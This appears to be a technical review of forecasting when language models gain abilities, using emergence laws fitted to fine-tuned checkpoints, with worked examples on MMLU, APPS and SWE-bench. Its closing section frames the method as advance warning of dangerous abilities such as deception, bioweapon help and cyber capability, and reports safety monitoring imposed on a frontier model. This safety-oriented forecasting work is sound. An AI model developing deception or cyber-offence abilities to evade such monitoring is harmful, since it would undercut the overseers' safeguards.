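A forecaster can do the same refitting without knowing the true elbow or training more models. If the forecast moves by a nat when one sample or one checkpoint is left out, it isn't reliable, however narrow its interval. On CommonsenseQA, this check would have revealed a problem that the bootstrap interval did not. The bootstrap draws individual runs at random, so nearly every resampled dataset contains runs from both samples and from most checkpoints. Leaving out a whole sample or checkpoint is a stricter test, but it would also have cast doubt on the full forecasts for MMLU and CoLA, which turned out to be accurate.

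### How many models to fine-tune

The number of runs follows from the design. Each checkpoint needs one run on the full training set and two on each subset size:

| Task | Checkpoints | Subset sizes | Fine-tuned models |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 6 | 6 | 78 |
| GSM8K | 8 | 6 | 104 |
| CommonsenseQA | 9 | 8 | 153 |
| CoLA | 9 | 10 | 189 |

That makes 524 models for four forecasts, not counting the extra runs Snell and colleagues used to choose the learning rate, batch size and warm-up length.

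Fine-tuning still takes little computation compared with pretraining, because most of the subsets are small. On MMLU, one pass through the data in all 78 runs covers about 290,000 questions. Even at 500 tokens per question and ten passes, the runs would process under 1.5 billion tokens, while the 3-billion-parameter model was pretrained on a trillion. For a developer who has already saved the checkpoints, finding suitable training examples may be harder than paying for the runs.

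### Where the examples come from

MMLU is the only one of the four tasks without an official training set. Training on its test questions worked only because MMLU has thousands of them and a separate validation set for scoring.

A newer test might have only 500 questions. Using 400 for training would leave 100 for scoring, and a score of 25 percent on 100 questions has a standard error of more than four points, so the start of a rise would be too small to distinguish from noise. The forecaster could rotate which questions are used for scoring, but this would require several times as many runs. The forecaster could also train on similar questions from other tests, which Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues showed also moves the MMLU elbow. But a question from another test may help more or less than one from the test itself, which makes it harder to extrapolate to a prompt with five of the test's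 own questions.

The forecast also depends on the kind of answers in the fine-tuning data. The models learned to produce written solutions, which GSM8K supplies, but many tests provide only final answers. For those tests, someone would have to write the solutions or generate them with a stronger model, and the elbow might move by a different amount.

The emergence law depends on the number of examples but not their quality. Luo, Long and colleagues (2026) showed in *TuneAhead* how much quality can affect a fine-tuned model's score. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Instruct more than 1,300 times with different datasets and settings, and trained a program to predict each model's MMLU score. The program used 14 measurements of the dataset, such as its size and share of near-duplicates, and 10 measurements from the first 100 steps of fine-tuning. Its typical error was 1.47 percentage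 points on 370 runs not used to train it. The error was 3.50 points with only the dataset measurements and 3.38 points with only the fine-tuning measurements.

Near-duplicates and outliers were among the strongest signs of a bad result. In one failed run, the measured duplicate rate was 77 percent, compared with a median of 39 percent in successful runs. Luo and colleagues removed near-duplicates and outliers from that dataset, lowered the learning rate, and changed the optimizer's settings. The score rose from 20.2 to 48.7 percent. Because they made these changes together, the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from cleaner data.

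Duplicates could distort an emergence law even if every subset is a random sample of the same dataset. If 8,000 examples consisted of 2,000 questions in four near-identical versions each, a random subset of 500 would contain about 455 different questions, while the full set would contain 2,000. Sixteen times as many examples would therefore include only about four times as many different questions. The elbow would then move less at the large sizes than it would with 8,000 different questions, which would change the fitted exponent and therefore the forecast.

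### Predicting fine-tuning results from small samples

Other researchers have used small subsets to predict how well a model will do after fine-tuning on a full dataset, usually to choose among many models without fine-tuning all of them. In *Selecting Large Language Model to Fine-tune via Rectified Scaling Law*, Lin, Huang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned 30 models, with 100 million to 7 billion parameters, on translation, summarisation and instruction data. They used subsets that doubled in size from 200 examples to about 1.6 million, and repeated each setting three times to reduce the effect of chance.

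With plenty of data, the loss on held-out examples followed the usual power law. With little data it fell more slowly than a power law allows. Lin and colleagues explain this by what the model already knows about the task from pretraining, and add a term P for it:

Loss(D) = b / (P + D^β) + ℓ

Here ℓ is the loss that remains however much fine-tuning data is added, and b and β are constants for a given model and task. When D^β is much smaller than P, adding examples barely changes the loss. This formula fitted the results with an average error of 0.007, compared with 0.036 for a power law with the same number of constants.

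The emergence law has a similar flat start, and an ordinary power law in D also did worse there. The similarity is encouraging but limited, because the emergence law describes an elbow across many checkpoints, while the other curve describes the loss of a single model after fine-tuning.

The two methods also extrapolate in opposite directions. Lin and colleagues start from the largest subset they have the compute to train on and keep halving it until the results no longer follow a straight line on logarithmic axes. They then discard the smaller subsets and extend the line up to the full dataset. An emergence law extrapolates down, into the range of small subsets that they discard.

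In *LENSLLM*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to model that region better by replacing P with a quantity computed from the neural tangent kernel, which describes how a training step on one example changes the model's output on another. Their predictions on a summarisation dataset correlated with the true results at up to 0.86, and across their tests the method saved up to 88.5 percent of the computation needed to fine-tune every model fully. But this method also predicts the loss after fine-tuning, on tasks where the loss improves from the start, and neither method forecasts what a stronger model will do from a prompt.

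*A Risk Decomposition Framework for Pre-Hoc Fine-Tuning Prediction* (Luo, Wang and Tang, 2026) examines how much testing is worthwhile. It splits the expected error of a prediction into a part that more computation can reduce and a part that it can't. Under the paper's assumptions, the reducible part eventually shrinks no faster than a power of the computation used, so each further reduction takes more computation than the last. With an emergence law, more random samples can reduce the error due to chance but not the error from a wrong formula.

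### Choosing the most informative runs

Some reduced designs were as accurate as the full one and used much less compute. On GSM8K, three spaced checkpoints and 39 runs gave an error of 0.019 nats, against 0.022 with all 104 runs. Nobody could have known beforehand which designs would work, so Snell and colleagues suggest borrowing from active learning, in which a program uses the results so far to choose the next experiment.

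Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spend Less, Fit Better*, built such a program for ordinary scaling laws. It works in a loop:

1. Fit the law to the existing results from 64 starting points, and keep the different fits that remain plausible.
2. For each possible new run, estimate how much its result would narrow the range of predictions for the large models of interest.
3. Divide this benefit by a power of the run's cost, carry out the run with the highest value, and start again.

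Across 65 scaling laws from eight kinds of experiment, formulas fitted to the runs the program chose explained on average 79 percent of the variation in the results to be predicted. Those runs used 10 percent of the total training compute in six kinds of experiment and 50 percent in the other two. Formulas fitted to the half of all available runs that used the least compute explained 32 percent, and formulas fitted to all the runs explained about 71 percent. More data can make a forecast worse if the formula is only approximately right, because the formula is then adjusted to match low-compute runs that behave differently from the high-compute ones.

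Li and colleagues also found the problem of the two curves in real results. They fitted one law from 2,048 starting points, using only the 12 percent of runs that took the least compute. Fits that closely matched those runs often predicted the runs with more compute poorly.

In the invented example, the program would look for a run that distinguishes α = 4 from α = 2. Fine-tuning the checkpoint at 1.90 nats on 2,000 examples should give 38.7 percent if α = 4 and 40.9 percent if α = 2. Fine-tuning a later checkpoint, at 1.84 nats, on only 200 examples should give 28.9 percent if α = 4 and 27.0 percent if α = 2. This difference is nearly as large, and the training takes about a tenth of the compute.

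The program would need to start with different runs to fit an emergence law. It begins with the runs that use the least compute, about 15 of them for a law with six parameters. Here those are the runs on the smallest subsets, where most checkpoints still score at the floor. Li and colleagues warn that their method may be unreliable when an abrupt change is neither visible in the early runs nor built into the formula. The formula for an emergence law includes the change as a hinge, but the early runs still have to show it. A forecaster would do better to start with a few large subsets that clearly raise the scores, then let the program work down toward the size at which the rise disappears.

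## Forecasts for harder tasks: competitive programming and software repair

Besides the OpenLLaMA forecasts, Snell and colleagues made a forecast for APPS without knowing the outcome. APPS is a collection of programming problems, many of them from competitions. One problem in their prompt is to write a program that repeatedly finds the longest run of zeros in an array and writes the current step number in the middle of that run.

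### The APPS forecast

The forecast uses LLaMA 2, a family of models that Meta trained on 2 trillion tokens each. With two solved problems in the prompt and one attempt per problem, the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models each solved 0.04 percent of the 5,000 APPS test problems (two problems), and the 70-billion-parameter model solved 0.16 percent (eight problems). Snell and colleagues counted all three models as pre-emergence. But a working program is almost impossible to guess, so the largest model may have had a trace of the ability. Repeated sampling, as in PassUntil, could have measured such low success rates more precisely.

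LLaMA 2 models may be weak at programming because Meta reportedly didn't choose their training text with code in mind. But they solve some problems on tests easier than APPS, such as HumanEval, so the text must have contained some code. Snell and colleagues therefore expected a larger model trained on the same text to eventually start solving APPS problems, and they tried to forecast when.

They fine-tuned each model on the full training set and on two random samples at each of nine smaller sizes, from half the set down to 1/256 of it (about 20 problems), for a total of 57 fine-tuned models. Fine-tuning again moved the elbow toward weaker models, which extends the earlier finding to a much harder task and to models with up to 70 billion parameters. The emergence law, extrapolated down to the two examples in the prompt, put the few-shot elbow at a loss of 1.361 nats, about 0.14 below that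 of the largest model.

### From a loss to a number of parameters

To work out how large a model with that loss would be, Snell and colleagues needed a curve of loss against size. They read the losses of four LLaMA 2 models off a graph that Meta had published: 1.75 nats at 7 billion parameters, 1.675 at 13 billion, 1.575 at 34 billion and 1.5 at 70 billion. Because Meta trained all four on the same amount of text, Snell and colleagues could fit the usual power law with a constant added. With N in billions of parameters, this version matches the four losses to within 0.003 nats and reproduces their conversions closely:

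L(N) = 0.40 + 1.602 / N^0.0883

Setting L to 1.361 and solving for N gives about 325 billion parameters. Snell and colleagues converted both of their 90 percent intervals in the same way:

| | Loss (nats) | Parameters (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Best fit | 1.361 | 325 |
| Interval from posterior sampling | 1.324 to 1.386 | 244 to 509 |
| Interval from bootstrap | 1.285 to 1.393 | 225 to 830 |

The curve is so shallow at this end that small errors in loss cause large errors in predicted size. A change of 0.01 nats shifts the predicted size by about an eighth. Here, the tolerance of 0.1 nats would cover sizes from about 106 billion to 1.1 trillion parameters.

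Both intervals also leave out uncertainty in the conversion curve, which has three constants fitted to only four points. Another curve, L(N) = 1.00 + 1.057 / N^0.175, passes within 0.005 nats of the same four points, which is probably the limit of accuracy when reading a printed graph. On that curve, the loss reaches 1.361 at about 460 billion parameters. Switching between the two curves changes the forecast by more than 40 percent, even with no error in the emergence law.

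### Why the forecast remains untested

Snell and colleagues present the APPS forecast as a proof of concept because they had no larger LLaMA 2 model to check it against. Training one with 325 billion parameters on the same 2 trillion tokens would take about 4·10²⁴ FLOP, less than twice the compute Google used to train PaLM. Meta changed the training text for Llama 3, so results from a larger Llama 3 model can't confirm or refute the forecast.

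There are reasons to trust this forecast less than those for OpenLLaMA. Its compute lead is about 4.6, slightly beyond the longest lead at which the method has succeeded. It also uses only three models, the minimum Snell and colleagues think is needed to fit a hinge. A third of the OpenLLaMA forecasts made from three checkpoints failed, and a forecaster with only three models can't leave one out to see whether the answer changes.

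### An emergence law for SWE-bench

*Predicting Emergent Software Engineering Capabilities by Fine-tuning*, a 2025 NeurIPS workshop paper, applies the method to SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports and feature requests from open-source Python projects. A model receives a report or request along with the project's code, and must change the code so that the project's tests pass.

The paper's abstract describes fine-tuning LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B on varying amounts of data. The success rate rose from 5 percent before fine-tuning to as much as 44 percent after. The fitted emergence law had an R² of 0.95 for LLaMA and 0.99 for Qwen, with typical errors of 2.22 and 1.02, presumably in percentage points. The abstract concludes that small fine-tuned models may let researchers predict how larger models will do on SWE-bench. It gives no score for a larger model without fine-tuning, which would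 be needed to test such a prediction.

A high R² means that the curve runs close to the scores used to fit it, all of which come from small models. A curve can fit these scores well and still give an inaccurate forecast, as the two invented emergence laws from the discussion of data show. Suppose the law with α = 4 is correct, and a forecaster measures the two example checkpoints' scores after fine-tuning them on 500, 2,000 and 8,000 examples. The wrong law, with α = 2, fits these six scores with an R² of 0.98 and a typical error of 1.3 points, but its few-shot forecast is off by 0.28 nats.

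Using one model from each family may cause a more basic problem. The abstract gives a separate R² for each model, which suggests a separate curve for each. Once a fine-tuned model is above the floor, the joint formula multiplies out to

Perf = A · k · (log D)^α + A · (C − L) + B + Δ

With a single model, the loss L never changes, so doubling the slope A and halving both k and C − L leaves every score the same. A model at 1.90 nats would therefore produce the same scores whether its few-shot elbow was at 1.80, or at 1.85 with a slope twice as steep. More fine-tuning data cannot distinguish the two cases, because the slope describes how scores change with loss and the forecaster has measured only one loss. A curve fitted to one model's scores could have an R² of 1 and still give no information about when a larger model will succeed.

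A better test would be to fit the emergence law to the smaller models in one family and compare the forecast with how the larger models score without fine-tuning. The Qwen3 family includes models with 4, 14 and 32 billion parameters, so researchers could at least begin this test without pretraining new models.

### Whether the models were really pre-emergence

A model at the 5 percent baseline on SWE-bench probably has some of the ability already, because a working repair, unlike the answer to a multiple-choice question, is practically impossible to guess. If so, the forecaster can extend a rising score and may not need an emergence law.

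However, the baseline could overstate the ability, because many SWE-bench problems are old enough that their solutions may have been in the pretraining text. A model that repairs a bug from memory may not be able to repair a new one. *ORACLE-SWE* (2026), which measures how much agents depend on particular pieces of information about a bug, included the older GPT-4o in its tests partly because it showed less sign of such contamination. Those tests used SWE-bench Verified, a subset that people have checked for quality.

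It is also unclear whether repair ability emerges suddenly. In *Measuring Emergent Capabilities of LLMs for Software Engineering*, O'Brien, Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues (2024) tested CodeGen models from 350 million to 16.1 billion parameters on several software tasks, including bug fixing, and found no evidence of sudden improvement with size. The models may have been too small to reach the threshold. But if scores on such tasks rise gradually from the start, there is no elbow for an emergence law to predict.

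### Tasks that combine many skills

SWE-bench is usually used to test agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps with tools such as a file viewer and a command line. To fix a bug, an agent has to understand the report, find the responsible code, write a change and notice when a test fails. Errors compound over these steps, as they do over the tokens of a long answer. An agent with an 80 percent chance of getting each of ten steps right will get all ten right only about 11 percent of the time.

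Snell and colleagues warn that fine-tuning may be less effective on tasks of this kind. They cite earlier work where fine-tuning on many tasks at once, with limited data, often improved a model's general abilities only slightly. They found their APPS results somewhat encouraging, but an APPS problem requires only a single program, written in one go.

Combined skills could also mislead the extrapolation. Suppose a task needs two skills, and each has its own emergence law. The agent succeeds only when it has both, so the elbow for the whole task is the lower of the two:

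E(D) = min(E₁(D), E₂(D))

Suppose the first skill follows the invented law with C = 1.80 and k = 0.0001, and the second with C = 1.60 and k = 0.0002. The second skill then appears later in prompted models, but fine-tuning affects it twice as strongly. The first skill limits the agent above about 800 fine-tuning examples, and the second limits it below that. A forecaster who fine-tunes on 1,000 examples or more sees only the first curve and predicts a few-shot elbow of 1.80 nats, which is 0.2 nats too early because the true elbow is 1.60. Smaller subsets would reveal the change only if some checkpoint still scored above zero after training on them.

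Experiments with software agents suggest that the component skills do matter. *Kimi-Dev* (2025) compares four versions of a model before and after training on recordings of agents at work. Two had first practised parts of software repair in a fixed sequence of steps. They generalised better than the base version to two other repair benchmarks, especially when there were few recordings to learn from. The value of 100 agent examples therefore depends on the skills the model already has. An emergence law can reflect those skills only through the model's pretraining loss.

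Fine-tuning on one complex task can also improve performance on others. *MindForge* describes training Qwen3.6-27B to write whole programs without seeing their source code. The model's average test pass rate on such tasks rose from 38 to 50 percent, and its scores improved on all seven software benchmarks that the training didn't cover. It gained 31 points on one C-to-Rust translation test, but only 5 on SWE-bench Verified. This is encouraging evidence that fine-tuning can reach combined skills, although the model was already a capable programmer.

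The training examples in *MindForge* came from an agent running another model, GLM-5.2. A forecaster can't get examples this way for an ability that no model has yet. People would have to record themselves doing the task, including their searches and failed attempts, because a finished repair doesn't show how someone reached it.

Brown, Du Toit and colleagues, in *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, tried to avoid fine-tuning. They built simple artificial tests of qualities such as persistence and adaptability, which they expected agents to need for long tasks. Scores on one adaptability test, modelled on research in developmental psychology, had a correlation of 0.95 with scores on SWE-bench, and three other tests had correlations above 0.8. One of the tests takes about ten steps, while many full tasks take hundreds. Their preliminary model predicted SWE-bench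 scores correctly, but with large error bars. A correlation among agents that already solve some problems doesn't establish that the simple skill appears first, so the tests can't yet be used to forecast from models that solve none. They could still help a forecaster identify which skill a small model lacks.

### SWE-bench in 2026

SWE-bench no longer offers a forecaster an ability that the strongest models lack. *ORACLE-SWE* describes SWE-bench Verified as saturated, since models such as GPT-5 solve more than 70 percent of it. Two published comparisons give a rough idea of how far fine-tuning can bring smaller models toward larger ones. *Skywork-SWE* (2025) lists agents that use a framework called OpenHands, and *SWE-TRACE* (2026) lists agents that use the simpler mini-SWE-Agent:

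| Model | Parameters | Extra training on software repair | Problems solved | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 32 billion | No | 6.4% | *Skywork-SWE* |
| SWE-Dev, based on Qwen2.5-Coder | 32 billion | Yes | 36.6% | *Skywork-SWE* |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | No | 32.4% | *Skywork-SWE* |
| SWE-TRACE-4B, based on Qwen3 | 4 billion | Yes | 38.9% | *SWE-TRACE* |
| SWE-TRACE-30B, based on Qwen3 | 30 billion | Yes | 63.5% | *SWE-TRACE* |
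| gpt-oss-120b | about 120 billion | No | 26.0% | *SWE-TRACE* |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Undisclosed | No | 74.2% | *SWE-TRACE* |

After extra training, a 32-billion-parameter model scored slightly higher than DeepSeek-V3, which is about twenty times its size. This resembles an emergence shift, but the models come from different families, and their original developers may have already trained them on software tasks. Nobody could have predicted the next large model's score directly from that of a fine-tuned small one.

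Researchers have since turned to harder benchmarks, including SWE-bench-Live and SWE-bench-Pro. *Longtail-SWE* (2026) adds 202 tasks in less widely used programming languages. To keep the test difficult, its developers ran Qwen 3.8 27B three times on each candidate task and dropped most of those it solved every time. This filter lowers Qwen's score on the finished benchmark, so a forecaster who used Qwen 3.8 27B as the small model could mistake the effect of the filter for a missing ability.

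## Which future models the forecast covers

An emergence law forecasts the pretraining loss at which models will gain an ability. The forecast holds for a future model only if that model has the same abilities as other models at the same loss. Snell and colleagues used several series of transformers, and the models within each series differed only in number of parameters and amount of training text. They warn that the forecasts may not apply to models with a very different architecture or a different training method.

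Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, call this assumption the "perplexity-capability correspondence" (perplexity is another way to express loss). It holds only for models trained on the same text, but developers often train models on different text, as Meta did with Llama 3.

### A change of training text

The second OpenLLaMA series, V2, shows what new text does. Its developers trained it on about a trillion tokens, as they had V1, but mixed RedPajama with filtered web pages and a large collection of program code. To put the two series on a common scale, Snell and colleagues measured the loss of both on held-out pages from C4, a public collection of web text. They then fitted a separate emergence law to the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints of each series and forecast the elbow on MMLU:

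| | V1 (nats on C4) | V2 (nats on C4) |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 2.254 | 2.311 |
| True elbow | 2.226 | 2.318 |
| Interval from sampling | 2.207 to 2.261 | 2.264 to 2.320 |
| Interval from bootstrap | 2.183 to 2.250 | 2.249 to 2.311 |

The forecasts correctly rank V2 first. A forecaster could have had some confidence in this order, since the sampling intervals don't overlap and the bootstrap intervals overlap only slightly. But the forecast gap between the series is 0.057 nats, well below the true gap of 0.092, and a random guess would order two series correctly half the time.

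The gap also shows why each recipe needs its own fit. Using the V1 forecast for V2 would have raised the error from 0.007 to 0.064 nats, though the larger error would still pass the 0.1-nat test.

Snell and colleagues propose using emergence laws to compare training texts with less compute. A text's benefit for an ability such as programming may appear only in large models, so a developer would normally have to train a large model on each candidate text. With emergence laws, it may be enough to train and fine-tune one small model per text.

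However, an elbow at a higher C4 loss doesn't by itself mean better text. RedPajama includes pages from C4, so V1 may predict C4 unusually well for its general ability, which would lower the C4 loss at its elbow. The two series also use different tokenizers, and Snell and colleagues don't mention correcting for that. If a V2 token covered 4 percent more text on average, two models that predict C4 equally well would differ by 4 percent in loss per token, which is the whole gap between 2.226 and 2.318. Neither problem spoils the individual forecasts, because each one compares models within a single series. But a developer choosing between texts should convert each elbow into the compute needed to reach it.

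### Task-like text makes the forecast late

The results of Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues imply that adding text resembling the test to the training data moves the few-shot elbow. Suppose a developer's new mixture has the same effect as fine-tuning on 500 task examples. In the invented example used to explain the emergence law, the elbow would move from 1.80 to about 1.95 nats, and a forecast based on the old mixture would be 0.15 nats too late. In the LLaMA 2 models, 0.1 nats corresponds to 2.6 times the compute, so the forecast would be off by about a factor of four in compute. That error could cancel the longest compute lead the method has achieved.

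The forecaster can avoid this by training a new small model on the new mixture and fitting the law again, but that requires knowing the mixture, which an outsider may not know.

### Architecture and optimizer

If the text stays the same, loss seems to survive a change of architecture fairly well. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, compared more than 6,000 checkpoints, including Llama transformers and Mamba models. Mamba is a state-space model, which carries a running summary of the text instead of looking back at every earlier token. They plotted each model's loss on the correct answers to nine tests, including MMLU and CommonsenseQA, against its loss on general text. The points followed a power law with offsets:

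L_task = K · (L_text − E_text)^κ + E_task

Here E_text and E_task are the lowest losses that models trained on a given text could reach, and K and κ are fitted constants. Changing the training text moved the curve substantially, and just removing duplicates from one collection shifted it slightly. Replacing Llama with Mamba, changing the model's size, or changing the usual training settings hardly moved it. The tokenizer generally made only a small difference once Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured loss per byte instead of per token.

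This partly answers the worry about state-space models, but it doesn't test the elbow. The models that Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained themselves had only about 420 million parameters, and the tests used the cloze format, in which scores tend to improve smoothly. One Mamba model never beat chance on the harder half of ARC, yet its loss on the correct answers fitted the curve as well as it did on other tests. Two architectures could therefore fit the same curve for loss but start to gain accuracy at different points.

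Some evidence suggests that architecture matters for particular skills. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, a network called MLP-Mixer was about ten times better than a transformer at learning which earlier positions matter in an artificial task. The advantage appeared only on that task.

The choice of optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the parameters during training, can also change a model's ability while barely changing its loss. Pretraining text comes from many sources, such as web pages, code and mathematics. Two models can have the same average loss even if one is close to the best parameters for every source and the other is far from most of them. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Nexus*, expected the first kind to do better on new tasks, so they designed an optimizer that favours it by making the updates from different sources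 point in similar directions. With a 3-billion-parameter model, pretraining loss stayed almost the same, while accuracy improved by 15 percent on GSM8K and 4 percent on HumanEval.

An emergence law fitted to models from an ordinary optimizer would miss such a gain, because the model's position on the law's horizontal axis doesn't change. Chen and colleagues set out to break the link, while Mayilvahanan and colleagues varied standard settings, so their results don't directly contradict each other. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) is harder to reconcile with Mayilvahanan and colleagues' findings. It compares models that differ only in weight decay, a standard setting that pulls parameters toward zero. In three of five groups, some models with similar pretraining loss performed differently on downstream tasks.

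### Distillation, mid-training and reinforcement learning

In distillation, a model learns to imitate the outputs of another, usually stronger model. Snell and colleagues named it as an untested case, and direct evidence is still thin. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), distilled models with 300 million parameters beat all other models of that size on three tests, as their lower loss suggested they would. But the researchers chose those tests because models of this size already do better than guessing on them, so the result can't show whether distillation moves an elbow.

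Many developers now add mid-training, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning with more code and mathematics and often longer inputs. Loss is a less reliable guide to ability in this stage. The *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) reports that test scores rose steadily as loss fell in the first training stage, but that a lower final loss sometimes went with worse scores in the second, possibly because the new text matched the tests poorly. In those cases, a forecaster who used loss to rank second-stage checkpoints from weak to strong would get the order wrong.

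In *HE-SNR* (2026, ICML), Wang, Fu and colleagues examined the same problem for software repair. They saved checkpoints of two Meituan models, with 68 and 560 billion parameters, while extending the maximum input from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens. They then fine-tuned each checkpoint on more than 10,000 recorded repair attempts and scored it on SWE-bench Verified. Perplexity before fine-tuning predicted the score poorly, even though they measured it on successful SWE-bench repairs rather than general text.

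Part of the reason is that adapting to longer inputs temporarily lowers the probability a model gives to tokens it used to predict confidently. After 200 steps of this training, the larger model's perplexity on the commands and code in those repairs had worsened, but its SWE-bench score had improved. Wang and colleagues therefore looked only at tokens where the model's probability was spread across roughly four or more options and the recorded token was among its ten most likely. For each of these tokens, they divided the recorded token's probability by the entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads probability across possible tokens, and then averaged the results. This average had a correlation of 0.96 with the SWE-bench scores.

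A measure like this could replace L in the emergence law, but nobody has tried it. It would first need testing on other models, because Wang and colleagues chose the cutoff for hesitation after studying the same two models, which their own company develops. It also needs recordings of successful repairs, which a forecaster won't have for an ability that no model has yet.

Reinforcement learning creates a simpler problem. It comes after pretraining, so it doesn't change a model's recorded pretraining loss, but it can raise the model's test scores a great deal, as in the 13-parameter experiment by Morris and colleagues. In such cases, pretraining loss describes the model only as it was before reinforcement learning.

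### Luck in the training run

Two models can also differ when trained with the same recipe. A training run depends on a random seed, a number that determines the initial parameters and the order of the text. The seed has little effect on loss. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026), a study of training with low-precision numbers, compared three repeats of the same trillion-token run for each of two models. Each model's final losses were within 0.07 percent of each other. At a loss of 2 nats, that is a difference of about 0.001 nats, a hundredth of the error that Snell and colleagues allow.

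Abilities can vary far more. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained 200 small transformers of each size, using different random seeds, to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40 digits. At many sizes, the runs fell into two clusters, one that could handle the longer numbers and one that could not. As size increased, the most common score jumped suddenly, while the share of successful runs mostly grew gradually. Researchers usually have only one run per size, so their graphs could show a sharp threshold or a smooth rise, depending on the seeds.

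Repeating the pretraining of a language model hundreds of times would be too expensive, so Zhao and colleagues imitated it. They took pretrained Qwen2.5 models, reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, and continued training on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture:

| Parameters | Share of MMLU in the text | Accuracy on MMLU across 80 runs |
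|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 5% | Mostly near 0% |
| 0.5 billion | 10% | One cluster near 0%, another at 25% or above |
| 0.5 billion | Above 20% | All around 25% or above |
| 1.5 billion | 10% | All around 25% or above |

The two clusters also appeared when Zhao and colleagues scored the models by their loss on the answers, so marking answers as simply right or wrong hadn't created them. The models' training losses formed a single smooth peak, and a forecaster who knew only a model's training loss couldn't have told which cluster it belonged to.

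However, these clusters differ somewhat from the MMLU elbow that Snell and colleagues forecast. Guessing would score 25 percent, so a model near 0 percent is failing to produce valid answers. Chance determined whether the small model learned the answer format, which is weak evidence of when its knowledge becomes usable. Resetting two layers is also a much smaller change than pretraining the model again.

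Zhao and colleagues trained models from scratch to turn statements into questions. The training examples fit both the correct rule, which depends on sentence structure, and a wrong rule based on word order. Across 80 runs with three-layer models, scores clustered around 70 percent. With six layers, most runs scored 100 percent and some scored zero. Larger models followed a rule more consistently, but chance still affected which rule they learned.

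*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* suggests that chance affects when a model gains an ability by affecting when it learns the necessary attention patterns. Attention is the mechanism that determines which earlier tokens a transformer draws on. The researchers studied ten Pythia training runs at each of five model sizes. Models first solved tasks such as repeating a sequence or completing a pattern at the same time as their attention suddenly changed. When the researchers copied the attention patterns of 16 components from the first successful checkpoint into the one before it, the earlier checkpoint gained most of the ability.

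Each of those tasks was a single example, whereas MMLU averages over many questions. If different questions depend on different attention patterns, good and bad luck will partly cancel out. If they all depend on one pattern, perhaps one that matches options to letters, the whole score could stay low until that pattern forms.

### A forecast as a probability

If the elbow varies between runs, no single loss separates models with the ability from models without it. Suppose that repeated runs of one recipe had MMLU elbows spread normally around 1.81 nats, with a standard deviation of 0.04. A new model would then have the following chance of being past its own elbow:

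| Loss of the new model (nats) | Chance of being past the elbow |
|---|---|
| 1.85 | 16% |
| 1.81 | 50% |
| 1.77 | 84% |
| 1.73 | 98% |

The intervals that Snell and colleagues report don't include this spread. More fine-tuning would narrow the intervals, but it wouldn't make the next run any more predictable. The three OpenLLaMA sizes agree closely, which suggests that the spread is small on those four tasks, but three runs are too few to rule out an occasional outlier.

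When runs' scores fall into two clusters, Zhao and colleagues recommend forecasting both the probability that a run succeeds and the score of a successful run. If 30 percent of runs score 60 percent and the rest score 25 percent, the average is 35.5 percent, which no run gets. Developers usually train only one model at the largest size, so they can't rely on an average.

Results from small models may also overstate the spread among larger ones. Larger models acquired the Pythia skills more reliably, and the larger Qwen model's scores had no cluster near zero on the mixture that split the smaller model's scores. But scores also split in the six-layer grammar models, so a forecaster can't assume that chance always matters less in larger models.

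### Whether a prompted base model is the right target

A few-shot forecast applies to a base model, which has only been pretrained. Most people use models that have also had extensive post-training, including fine-tuning on instructions and reinforcement learning. For agent tasks, a base model's score may be uninformative. Wang and colleagues describe fine-tuning as a prerequisite for any meaningful SWE-bench score, because the model must learn to follow instructions and use tools over many steps.

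Since post-training often brings out abilities that a prompt doesn't, a few-shot forecast will tend to be too late for the finished product. The forecaster might correct for this by reading the emergence law's curve at the number of task examples equivalent to the post-training, rather than at the few examples in a prompt. To estimate this number, the forecaster could give a small checkpoint the same general post-training and find the fine-tuning subset that produces the same score. In the invented example, if the checkpoint at 1.90 nats scored 29.5 percent after post-training, that would match its score after fine-tuning on 500 task examples and put the elbow at 1.95 nats instead of 1.80.

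Nobody has tested this correction, and it assumes that post-training helps small and large models equally. Reinforcement learning probably helps small models less, since a weak model produces few successes to reinforce. The correction also fails if the small checkpoint still scores at the floor after post-training, since many different numbers of examples would match that score.

The few-shot target is still useful for comparing pretraining texts because it excludes the effects of post-training. But it doesn't give a safe latest point for when finished models will have an ability, because post-training for one purpose can weaken a different ability. Wang and colleagues found that fine-tuning on software repair made their models' predictions worse at exactly the uncertain tokens that best predicted success. A finished model may therefore lack something its base model could do from a prompt.

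## Use as advance warning of dangerous abilities

Snell and colleagues developed emergence laws partly with safety in mind. They argue that policymakers need time to assess and prepare for abilities such as deception, helping with biological weapons and writing malicious software. Without forecasts, people can only speculate about when these abilities will appear. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, also warns that a dangerous ability that appears suddenly may leave too little time for safeguards.

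Preparation can be slow. CSET describes a RAND Corporation experiment in which groups of researchers, some with a language model and some without, spent hundreds of hours writing and scoring plans for biological attacks. The model didn't seem to help. These trials weren't finished until about a year after GPT-4's release, so a trial of a more dangerous model might end long after the public had started using it.

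Safeguards take time too. In August 2026, OpenAI concluded that its unreleased model Astra might have reached the critical threshold for cyber capability in its Preparedness Framework, the document it uses to judge whether a model is too dangerous to release. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI made a new form of monitoring, which takes about 20 percent more compute, mandatory for its most capable training runs. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) adds that many research projects involving Astra or cyber abilities stayed paused until they could meet a tougher security standard. A reliable forecast might have let OpenAI do some of this work before it had the model.

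### From compute leads to months

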